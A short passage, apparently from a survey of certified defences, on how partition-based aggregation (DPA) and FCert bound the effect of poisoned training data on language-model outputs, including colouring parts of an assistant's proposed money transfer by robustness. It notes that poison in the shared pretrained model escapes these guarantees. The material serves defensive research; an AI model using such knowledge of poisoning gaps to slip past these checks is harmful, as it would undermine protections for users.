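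Guarantees that the text stays exactly the same cover much shorter passages. With 20 models trained on human preferences, plain DPA guaranteed an average of about six tokens against one alteration and fewer than three tokens against three alterations. A few-shot classifier doesn't face this problem because it gives only one label.

Ghitu and Wicker also show how a deployed system might present certificates. Before an assistant transfers money, it could colour each part of the proposed command by how many alterations it would take to change that part, and flag weak parts for the user to check. This applies the threshold rule to pieces of an answer. Like FCert, it assumes that neither the prompt nor the pretrained model has been manipulated. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so poison in that model could affect every vote.
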